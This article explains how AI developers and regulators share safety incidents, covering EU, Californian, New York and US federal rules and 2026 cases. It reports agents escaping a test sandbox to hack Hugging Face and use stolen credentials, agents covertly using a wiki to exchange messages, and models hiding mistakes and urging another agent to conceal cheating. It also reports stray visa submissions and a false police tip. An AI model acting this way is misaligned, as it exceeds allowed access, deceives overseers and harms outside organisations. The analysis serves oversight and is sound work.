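# Proactive and On-Request Sharing of AI Safety Incidents Between Developers and Regulators

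## What proactive and on-request sharing are

A company that builds AI systems can share information about a safety incident with a public authority proactively or on request. Proactive sharing means reporting the incident before anyone asks about it, while on-request sharing means answering the authority's questions. Formal models of communication call these push and pull, or sender-initiated and receiver-initiated communication. The choice between them became a practical matter for governments in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

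The sender is a frontier developer ("developer" for short), a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The receiver is a regulator, meaning any public body with a right to receive incident information or to ask for it, whether or not it can also punish. The European Commission's AI Office receives reports and sends questions, and since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Singapore's government has asked developers for information without setting a deadline. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed also sending information about risks and incidents to competing developers and independent experts, while sharing details of training only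 with governments.

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer set. Some definitions require harm. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a monitor that sorts events into incidents and hazards, cites direct harm to property and organisational assets. The difference matters for events that cause no clear damage. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages in roughly 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover is hard to classify under a definition that requires harm, but it is plainly an incident under the wider one because OpenAI never meant its agents to do it.

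A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Kolt and colleagues use the term for harms that did not materialise, and they say developers should report near misses as well as actual incidents. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. On 8 May 2026 an OpenAI agent tried to get round a block on internet access and failed; on 26 May other agents succeeded, which was an incident. The 8 May attempt is a near miss if the test is whether the block held, though a strict reader could count the attempt itself as a step outside the limits.

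### Who starts, and who must answer

Whether the developer or the regulator starts an exchange is separate from whether the law requires the developer to share. Some proactive sharing is legally required and some is voluntary, and the same is true of replies to a regulator's request. People often use "proactive" as if it meant voluntary, and assume that a company must answer a regulator's question.

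| | The law compels the developer | The developer is free to decline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer starts (proactive) | Mandatory report: OpenAI's incident report to the European Commission on the German wiki | Voluntary briefing: OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission about their agents' break-ins before going public, July 2026 |
| The regulator starts (on request) | Binding request: the AI Office's first formal requests for information, late August 2026 | Informal question: Singapore's call on developers to share incidents at once, October 2026 |

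Real examples don't fit these categories perfectly. OpenAI's filing on the wiki took the form that the AI Act prescribes for serious incidents, but it may still have been voluntary. TNW found that neither side had explained which obligation it fell under, and a Commission spokesman would not say when it arrived. The July briefings were more clearly voluntary. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. The AI Office later judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report.

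The August requests were binding, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as the AI Office's first use of its investigatory powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Their safety questions concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in general, so the requests are a better example of the legal form than of a question about an incident.

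Singapore's request had no such force. K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised to alert affected bodies once the company was confident an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a timeline, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*.

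The same request for information can be voluntary at one time and mandatory at another. Before the AI Office's full powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that requests for information would become mandatory in August 2026, Agence Europe reported. For some AI systems, the AI Office can also send a "simple" request, according to Mondaq. A company may ignore this kind of request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

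### Hard cases

Some exchanges follow both a request and an event, so they fit both definitions. A workable test is to look at what happened last before the information was shared. If a regulator's question came last, the sharing was on request. If the developer had just discovered the event, or a scheduled date had arrived, the sharing was proactive.

If a law obliges developers to file a summary of incidents every quarter, the filing is compulsory but still proactive, because the legislature has not asked about any particular event and the developer decides which events to include. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, favour periodic reports as models in internal use become more important, and suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and aggregate what they file. A regulator with an aggregated summary would know that something had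 happened but would have to ask for the details.

Reports made under a standing request to report all events of one kind, such as Singapore's, are proactive, even though the government asked first. The government does not know when the next incident occurs, so the developer has to notice it, judge that it qualifies and report it. The request therefore works as a reporting rule without legal force. An Australian case shows the limits of such a request. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of its past records, and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. A standing request might have shortened the delay between August and 10 September, but it could not have shortened the delay between June and August, because OpenAI had not yet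 found the breach.

Follow-up questions are easier to classify if each message is counted separately. On 6 November 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents of the preceding months, including how many had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said the Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The reports were push and the November questions were pull. The questions also differ from a standing request, even though the Office could not name every event it was asking about, because they concerned past events and the information was shared in response to them.

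Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. That is neither push nor pull, since the developer sent the regulator nothing and the regulator had asked for nothing, although the regulator can ask once it has seen the news. A developer's own blog post is also neither, because it is addressed to the public rather than reported to an authority, even if officials read it the same morning. Informal contact also differs from a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that in September the AI Office knew of another OpenAI incident, known as "RubyGems", and was in touch with the company about it, but that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report.

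### The industry's three terms

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities that people tend to confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. It runs in several directions, depends heavily on trust and aims at learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after a qualifying event, usually required by law and used for oversight. Incident response is the work of containing and recovering from an incident as it unfolds, done mostly by the developer's own staff.

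This partly matches the distinction between push and pull. A developer that briefs an agency on a worrying test result is sharing information in the Forum's sense and making a voluntary proactive report. A developer that files a notice required by statute is doing incident reporting, and its report is also proactive. The Forum, however, calls incident reporting "reactive", meaning that the company reacts to an event. In the push and pull sense, a company is reactive only when it responds to a regulator's question.

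The bigger mismatch is that the Forum's scheme has no clear place for questions from regulators. In its comparison, incident reporting typically goes from industry to authority, and none of its three activities is defined by an official asking and a company answering. Incident response can involve both proactive and on-request sharing, since a developer may volunteer facts to an agency during a crisis and later answer its questions.

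The Forum's terms also reflect its recommendation that near misses and other low-severity events be shared mainly voluntarily. It argues that broad mandatory triggers would make important reports harder to find and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. That may be right, but the companies making the argument are the ones that would have to report. The distinction between push and pull sharing doesn't settle whether reporting near misses should be mandatory, since either kind can cover them.

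### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left their test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Unless another source is cited, the dates below come from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The report is OpenAI's own account, though CrowdStrike, a security firm the company hired, helped validate its key findings.

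- Late May: a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next serious alarm, in July, were unaware of the board and of what it implied, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
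- 5 to 7 July: after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations the next day.
- 11 to 13 July: agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did not know.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous agent system, stated that the company had informed law enforcement, and acknowledged that it did not know which model lay behind the attack.
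- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence of a connection, the two companies compared what they had, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role to the public. On the Commission official's account it had already told the Commission in private.
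- 24 July: under pressure from security researchers and executives for more detail, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune (2026) reported.
- 28 July: OpenAI added that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour.

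Most of the messages in this record went from one company to another or from a company to the public. Hugging Face went to the authorities, but as the victim of the breach rather than the developer of the models. OpenAI's only known notice to a regulator in July was its private one to the Commission, and the date of that notice is uncertain. If the official's statement is exactly right, OpenAI gave the notice after it made the connection on 20 July and before it published on the 21st. However, the official was speaking of OpenAI and Anthropic together and gave no dates.

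For a week after the breach ended, OpenAI could not have reported it, because nobody there had linked it to the company's agents. A duty to report harm to outsiders would first have applied on 20 July, one day before OpenAI went public anyway. A duty to report agents that act outside their limits could have applied in late May, some six weeks before the breach, but only if the team that saw the signs had recognised them as reportable and passed them on. Buie-Moltz points out in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that organisations cannot disclose behaviour they never detect. He also quotes Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, who worries that badly designed rules would discourage companies from volunteering what they know.

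A power to request information would have been useless before 16 July, since no regulator had a reason to use it. From that day, an authority could have asked every developer whether its models were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the 17th only about its data, so a direct question might have revealed the connection a few days sooner, though still after the damage. The case for asking is stronger in the weeks that followed. In July, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, among other things, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents beforehand. It had, in May, but the public didn't learn this until 26 August, when the company chose to publish it.

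Neither a duty to report nor a power to request information was fully available at the time. Arnold and Llerena argue that the breach may have fallen outside the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. TNW points to a similar gap in the EU, where the duty covers models on the market, but the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased prototype. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. It is unclear whether a wider duty to report or a power to request information that was already in force would have served governments better that summer.

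## Reports the developer must or may send first

A rule on proactive reporting has six parts. The trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable, and the reporting clock is the time the developer has to report it, counted from a defined moment such as discovery. The rule must also specify what the report contains, who receives it, who else may read it, and what penalty a developer may face for not reporting. Lawmakers can be strict about one part and lax about another, so a rule with a deadline of hours may still produce few reports if few events trigger it.

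Four laws on frontier AI require developers to report safety incidents: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The first two are in force today, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena found that the three American laws all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically.

| | EU AI Act (Article 55) and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
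|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Clock | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Content | Harm, chain of events, model involved and response, with the root cause to follow | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
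| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines in days. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It has ten days to report a death, and 15 for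 serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

All four deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the Code, the developer needs only a reasonably likely suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The first report can therefore be brief, and the developer can add the root cause, any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns of near misses later.

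California requires only one short report. The developer may amend it after learning more, but the law does not require updates or a final report. The fines apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size. The European maximum is at least ten times as high.

The differences between the reporting deadlines would have mattered little in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. If the breach had been reportable everywhere and every law had been in force, the deadlines would have fallen on about 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. OpenAI went public on 21 July, before any of them. The content requirements would have mattered more, since OpenAI published the details only on 26 August, and of these laws only the EU rules require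 a full account of causes.

### Who receives the report and who else can read it

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect the confidential information they receive. These rules matter to developers because a useful report may describe an unpatched weakness or an unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need such assurances, but object that some state laws restrict what a state may do with developers' assessments of their own internal use of models, even if the assessments reveal something that matters to national security. They argue that once a report's information exists, society has already spent most of the resources needed to produce it, so governments should pass it to the officials who most need it, as long as they can keep it confidential. Article 78 already allows some of this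 sharing, since the Commission and EU countries can give confidential information to regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the laws are working. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents broke into, and developers' announcements. The brief takes this as a sign of gaps in the reporting rules. That may be right, but the public would have depended on the same sources if developers had filed every required report and the authorities had kept them confidential. The treatment of the Hugging Face breach in California is better evidence of a gap.

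### The Hugging Face breach under the American definition

The three state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
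- a model uses deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under two further conditions.

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it could only qualify under the deception part of the definition. The omission is starkest in the part on loss of control. An agent could escape its developer and spend weeks on other companies' computers without meeting that part, as long as it hurt no one. Arnold and Llerena add that if only events involving mass harm are reportable, the government learns little from the law that it would not already know.

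Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining category's three elements in turn. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents bypassed the company's restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The unauthorised message board doesn't settle the question, because the agents didn't necessarily conceal it.

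The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, so that developers don't have to report deception they set out to provoke. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, based on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which they were meant to attack targets in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met because, as far as they knew, nobody had designed the test to bring about an attack on a real company.

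Finally, the deception must have happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. Agents that can hack on their own are more dangerous than agents that cannot, but most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the potential for harm. If any such increase is enough, a developer would have to report almost every new model that deceived it. If instead the incident has to point towards 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, the theft of some benchmark answers falls far short.

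They conclude that it is unclear whether the laws cover the breach. It was the best-known AI incident of the year, and OpenAI called it unprecedented, but according to GovAI, California officials have since said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. No other US state's officials are known to have taken a position on it.

### Triggers that depend on the answer

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive, and whether the incident points to greater catastrophic risk, before it can tell whether it must report. Finding out may take weeks of investigation. A report is supposed to start that investigation and let the government follow it, so a trigger that depends on the results comes too late. California also requires the report to state why the incident qualifies, so a developer that is unsure whether it does cannot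 complete the report.

The problem is worse because the developer itself decides whether its agents' behavior was deceptive. If it concludes that they were resourceful but not deceptive, it files no report, and the regulator has no chance to disagree. A company could reach that conclusion in good faith, but an outsider could not tell its silence from concealment.

Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest unexpected events, events that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Loss of control or deception would be enough for a report but no longer necessary. GovAI recommends extending the duty to report to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Neither proposal makes the other redundant.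 A European rule that covered internal models would still need a suitable definition of a serious incident, and the American definition already covers internal models but excludes most of what they do.

There are good reasons to keep triggers narrow. A government that fines companies for failing to report has to tell them in advance what they must report, and "more than 50 people" is much clearer than "unexpected". Researchers find unexpected behaviour in new models all the time. Anthropic's October report on its own models, discussed below, includes cases in which a model used free link-shortening services to get round a length limit in one of its tools. Although the model had worked around a restriction, an emergency office would probably have no use for a report about it. The Frontier Model Forum's worry that broad triggers would bury important reports also applies here.

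Wide triggers can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena note that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law does not specify how thorough the assessment must be, the company has a reason to do it badly or not at all. They also expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They propose setting minimum standards for assessments rather than narrowing the trigger.

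Most of this disagreement disappears if the trigger depends on how much work the report requires. Arnold and Llerena suggest a wide trigger for light reports and a narrow one for burdensome ones. Where speed matters, the developer would send a simple notice first and a fuller account once the incident is over or when officials ask for it. The EU's Code of Practice already partly works this way, since a suspicion is enough to start the reporting deadline and the developer can report the root cause later. A two-sentence notice takes little work even if the event turns out to be trivial, and the developer can write one before settling whether its model was deceptive.

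The remaining difficulty is legal certainty. "Most likely to change understanding" is a sensible aim for a legislature, but a compliance officer would find it hard to apply as a test. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the trigger by regulation and drop kinds of event once they are well understood. This would work only if the agency has people who understand the incidents, and in the meantime companies would face a changing requirement.

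### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

Federal law does not fill the gap. A Reuters explainer published by CNA on 16 September found no broad requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a week earlier that the Trump administration's AI framework had no standard for public incident reporting, and that the industry had no formal process of its own.

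Some general laws require companies to disclose certain incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. According to CNA, all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data was exposed in a breach. These laws protect investors and the owners of data, so a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it to anyone. Stock-market rules apply only to listed companies, and Anthropic did not file for a listing until October.

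The government's position changed that month because an unreleased Anthropic research model had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report that draws on Axios, puts the number of applications at one in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

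Anthropic discovered this and several other cases in late September. It informed the State Department on 8 October and the White House's Super Intelligence Force on 9 October, when it also published its own account. President Trump had created the Force five days earlier to coordinate policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence" or "SI". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force.

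The Force responded on 9 October with a statement telling the whole industry that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. According to TVN24, notification was "not optional". In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) quoted the Force's leaders as warning that delay "will not be tolerated". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

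As a reporting rule, the statement is incomplete in almost every part. It calls for companies to report "immediately" but does not say whether that means immediately after the incident or after its discovery. It covers any incident involving a company's models but does not define an incident. It names several recipients, since the Force wanted Anthropic to cooperate with law enforcement and be open with the affected organisations and the public. There was also no established federal channel for such reports. Six days later, at its first formal meeting, the Force gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, the job of designing one.

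The legal force of the statement is equally unclear. Officials told reporters that they were "now requiring" notification, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, but Axios noted that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties. Participants in the 15 October meeting discussed no new laws or rules. MeriTalk reported that two days later, Clayton cited the visa forms as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the demand did not already bind companies.

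This reference classes the demand as a standing request, like Singapore's, and the reports it produces as proactive. A developer that ignored it would break no identified reporting law but might still face consequences. CNA notes that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that conceal known dangers from consumers, and the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the Force's leaders.

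None of the state laws would clearly have required Anthropic to report the visa forms. They hurt no one, and nothing published so far suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. A second case from the same disclosure shows how narrow the deception category is. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. Even if the model had meant to mislead the police, the tip would not have qualified, because the definition covers only deception aimed at the developer.

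The Philadelphia case also shows that a short reporting deadline can save little time when the developer discovers an incident late. The police say Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told them in the week of 5 October. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay came before the discovery. California's 15-day deadline would have run from 28 September, and Anthropic told the police within that time. A demand for "immediate" disclosure could have saved about a week.

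### The federal practices of 16 October

A day after the Force's meeting, NIST (the federal standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) jointly published a much more precise document, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as significant "uninstructed" behaviour by an agent that undermines the rules or safeguards its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight.

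This definition requires neither harm nor deception, and it applies whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the problem, with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target. An incident can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hoefer thinks the visa forms case looks a lot like a control incident, even though it involved no hacking.

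The summer's events involving OpenAI would be classified very differently under this definition. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify, and the unauthorised message board and internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May very probably would too. The agencies also define a "control near-miss" as an event that stopped short of an incident but made one imminent or reasonably foreseeable. The failed attempt on 8 May to get round an internet block fits this description well.

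An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, according to the National Law Review. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent follows them (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the attack falls outside the definition. The same is true of a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor. The definition separates agents that act on their own from agents that outsiders direct, but it brings back a mild form of Arnold and Llerena's objection, because a developer may not know on the first day which of the two it has. The consequences are less serious than under the state laws, because nobody faces a fine for classifying the event wrongly and a hacked agent may be reportable as an ordinary cybersecurity incident anyway.

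The practices recommend much more extensive reporting than the state laws require. Developers should preserve model weights, tamper-resistant logs and rejected actions as far as an investigation needs them, analyse root causes and write an after-action report. They should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with each party's incident responders. After filing any legally required report, they should voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

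The practices are not law, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If courts agree, a developer that ignored them could be held liable, though only after something had gone wrong and someone had sued.

It is also somewhat unclear who will read the reports. NIST's centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer that meant to confide in technical specialists may want to know whether anyone else will see its report.

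As of early December, the Force does not appear to have published the wider reporting system it promised in October. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also discussed liability relief, although accounts differ on whom it would protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes an incentive for AI companies to report, while Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes help for companies that suffer such attacks. The Force's 120 days, counted from the meeting on 15 October, end in mid-February 2027.

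### What developers have promised to disclose

Until a federal rule exists, much of what Americans learn about incidents depends on promises. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. On 3 December they accepted deadlines of 31 December for an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The White House statement, as summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, included no date for incident reporting. An auditor might find unreported incidents, but it is unclear from the summary whether the auditor would have to report them to the government.

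OpenAI's disclosure framework of 16 September is the most detailed promise so far. It grew out of a Reuters report earlier that month that OpenAI officials had known about their agents' takeover of the German wiki and chosen not to disclose it. The company replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also promised to write criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach.

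Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether it warrants public disclosure. According to the Reuters report carried by The Standard, the process is meant to allow publication before anyone has fully explained the behaviour. This makes OpenAI's promise better designed on this point than the American statutes. A separate category covers complex investigations that involve third parties, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have belonged there.

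Six reports came with the framework, the earliest about a case from October 2025. They describe models that hid mistakes from users, uploaded files to the internet to have something to cite, used websites or software repositories to exchange information, or left instructions for future versions of themselves. In one case, an unreleased model passed unauthorised instructions to an agent during training, telling it "You do not answer to corporations or governments" and urging it to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating.

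Few of these cases would meet the harm-based triggers of the state laws, so the framework brings out information that the laws do not. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual instances and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. They also don't include every known case or represent the full range or severity of what the framework covers, so a reader cannot tell whether the six are typical or just the ones OpenAI was ready to publish.

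Anthropic made a similar commitment. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which revealed the visa forms, is part of an effort to publish accounts of model behaviour more often than its existing schedule of a document with each model release and a risk report every three to six months. The October report withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gives less detail about each case for the same reason. Anthropic also privately briefed the White House and notified each agency concerned.

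As Reuters describes it, OpenAI's framework covers only publication and does not commit the company to telling a regulator about anything it decides not to publish. OpenAI's own teams make that decision, and there is no public record of the cases they investigate and set aside. To learn how many such cases exist, an official would have to know about the flagging system and have the power to request its records.

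## Requests the regulator can make

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office first used that power three weeks later. A regulator needs a legal basis for a request, because otherwise the company can decline. The request also needs a question specific enough for the company to know when it has answered it, a deadline, and a penalty for false or missing answers. The regulator needs staff who can understand the reply and notice what is missing.

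When a regulator's requests have no legal force, what it can learn about a model depends on what the company chooses to offer, as events in spring 2026 show. In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, which had set off a debate about AI and hacking, but had not obtained access. A spokesman would not tell reporters whether the Commission had asked for it. Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported.

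### The EU's powers, step by step

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the documentation the Act requires, and further information | Further information must be necessary to assess compliance | August 2026, and again in the autumn |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself | Earlier answers are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | None |
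| Measures (Article 93) | Ask the developer to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently | None |

The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer must answer. Its lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains responsible for anything false or missing. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt a request if it justifies its need for the information.

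Article 91 does not fix the length of the deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation requires the Commission to consider the developer's right to be heard and the need for a prompt investigation, and a developer with good reasons can ask for more time. The Code of Practice's reporting deadlines are measured in days, so a request may produce fuller information than a first report but probably won't produce it sooner.

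The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request restarts that period, even if it goes unanswered, normally up to a total of ten years. An invitation to a "structured dialogue", the talks that the AI Office may hold with a developer before making a formal demand, also restarts it.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, whether or not the Office has asked any questions. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, evaluators may get access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. It may appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts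 they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

An evaluation can show whether a model still tends to break out of its test environment. It is less useful for establishing what an agent did months ago, because that depends on the developer's logs and what its staff remember. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates AI systems under its sole supervision, such as those a developer builds on its own model. Articles 91 to 93 do not give it those powers for the models themselves. Unless the Office treated OpenAI's agents as a system of that kind, it would have to ask the company in writing what its staff saw on the unauthorised message board in May, and rely on the reply the company prepared.

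Once the European Commission has enough information, it can ask a developer to make changes. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it can also accept the developer's own commitments to reduce a systemic risk, make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it provisionally finds that the developer has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response.

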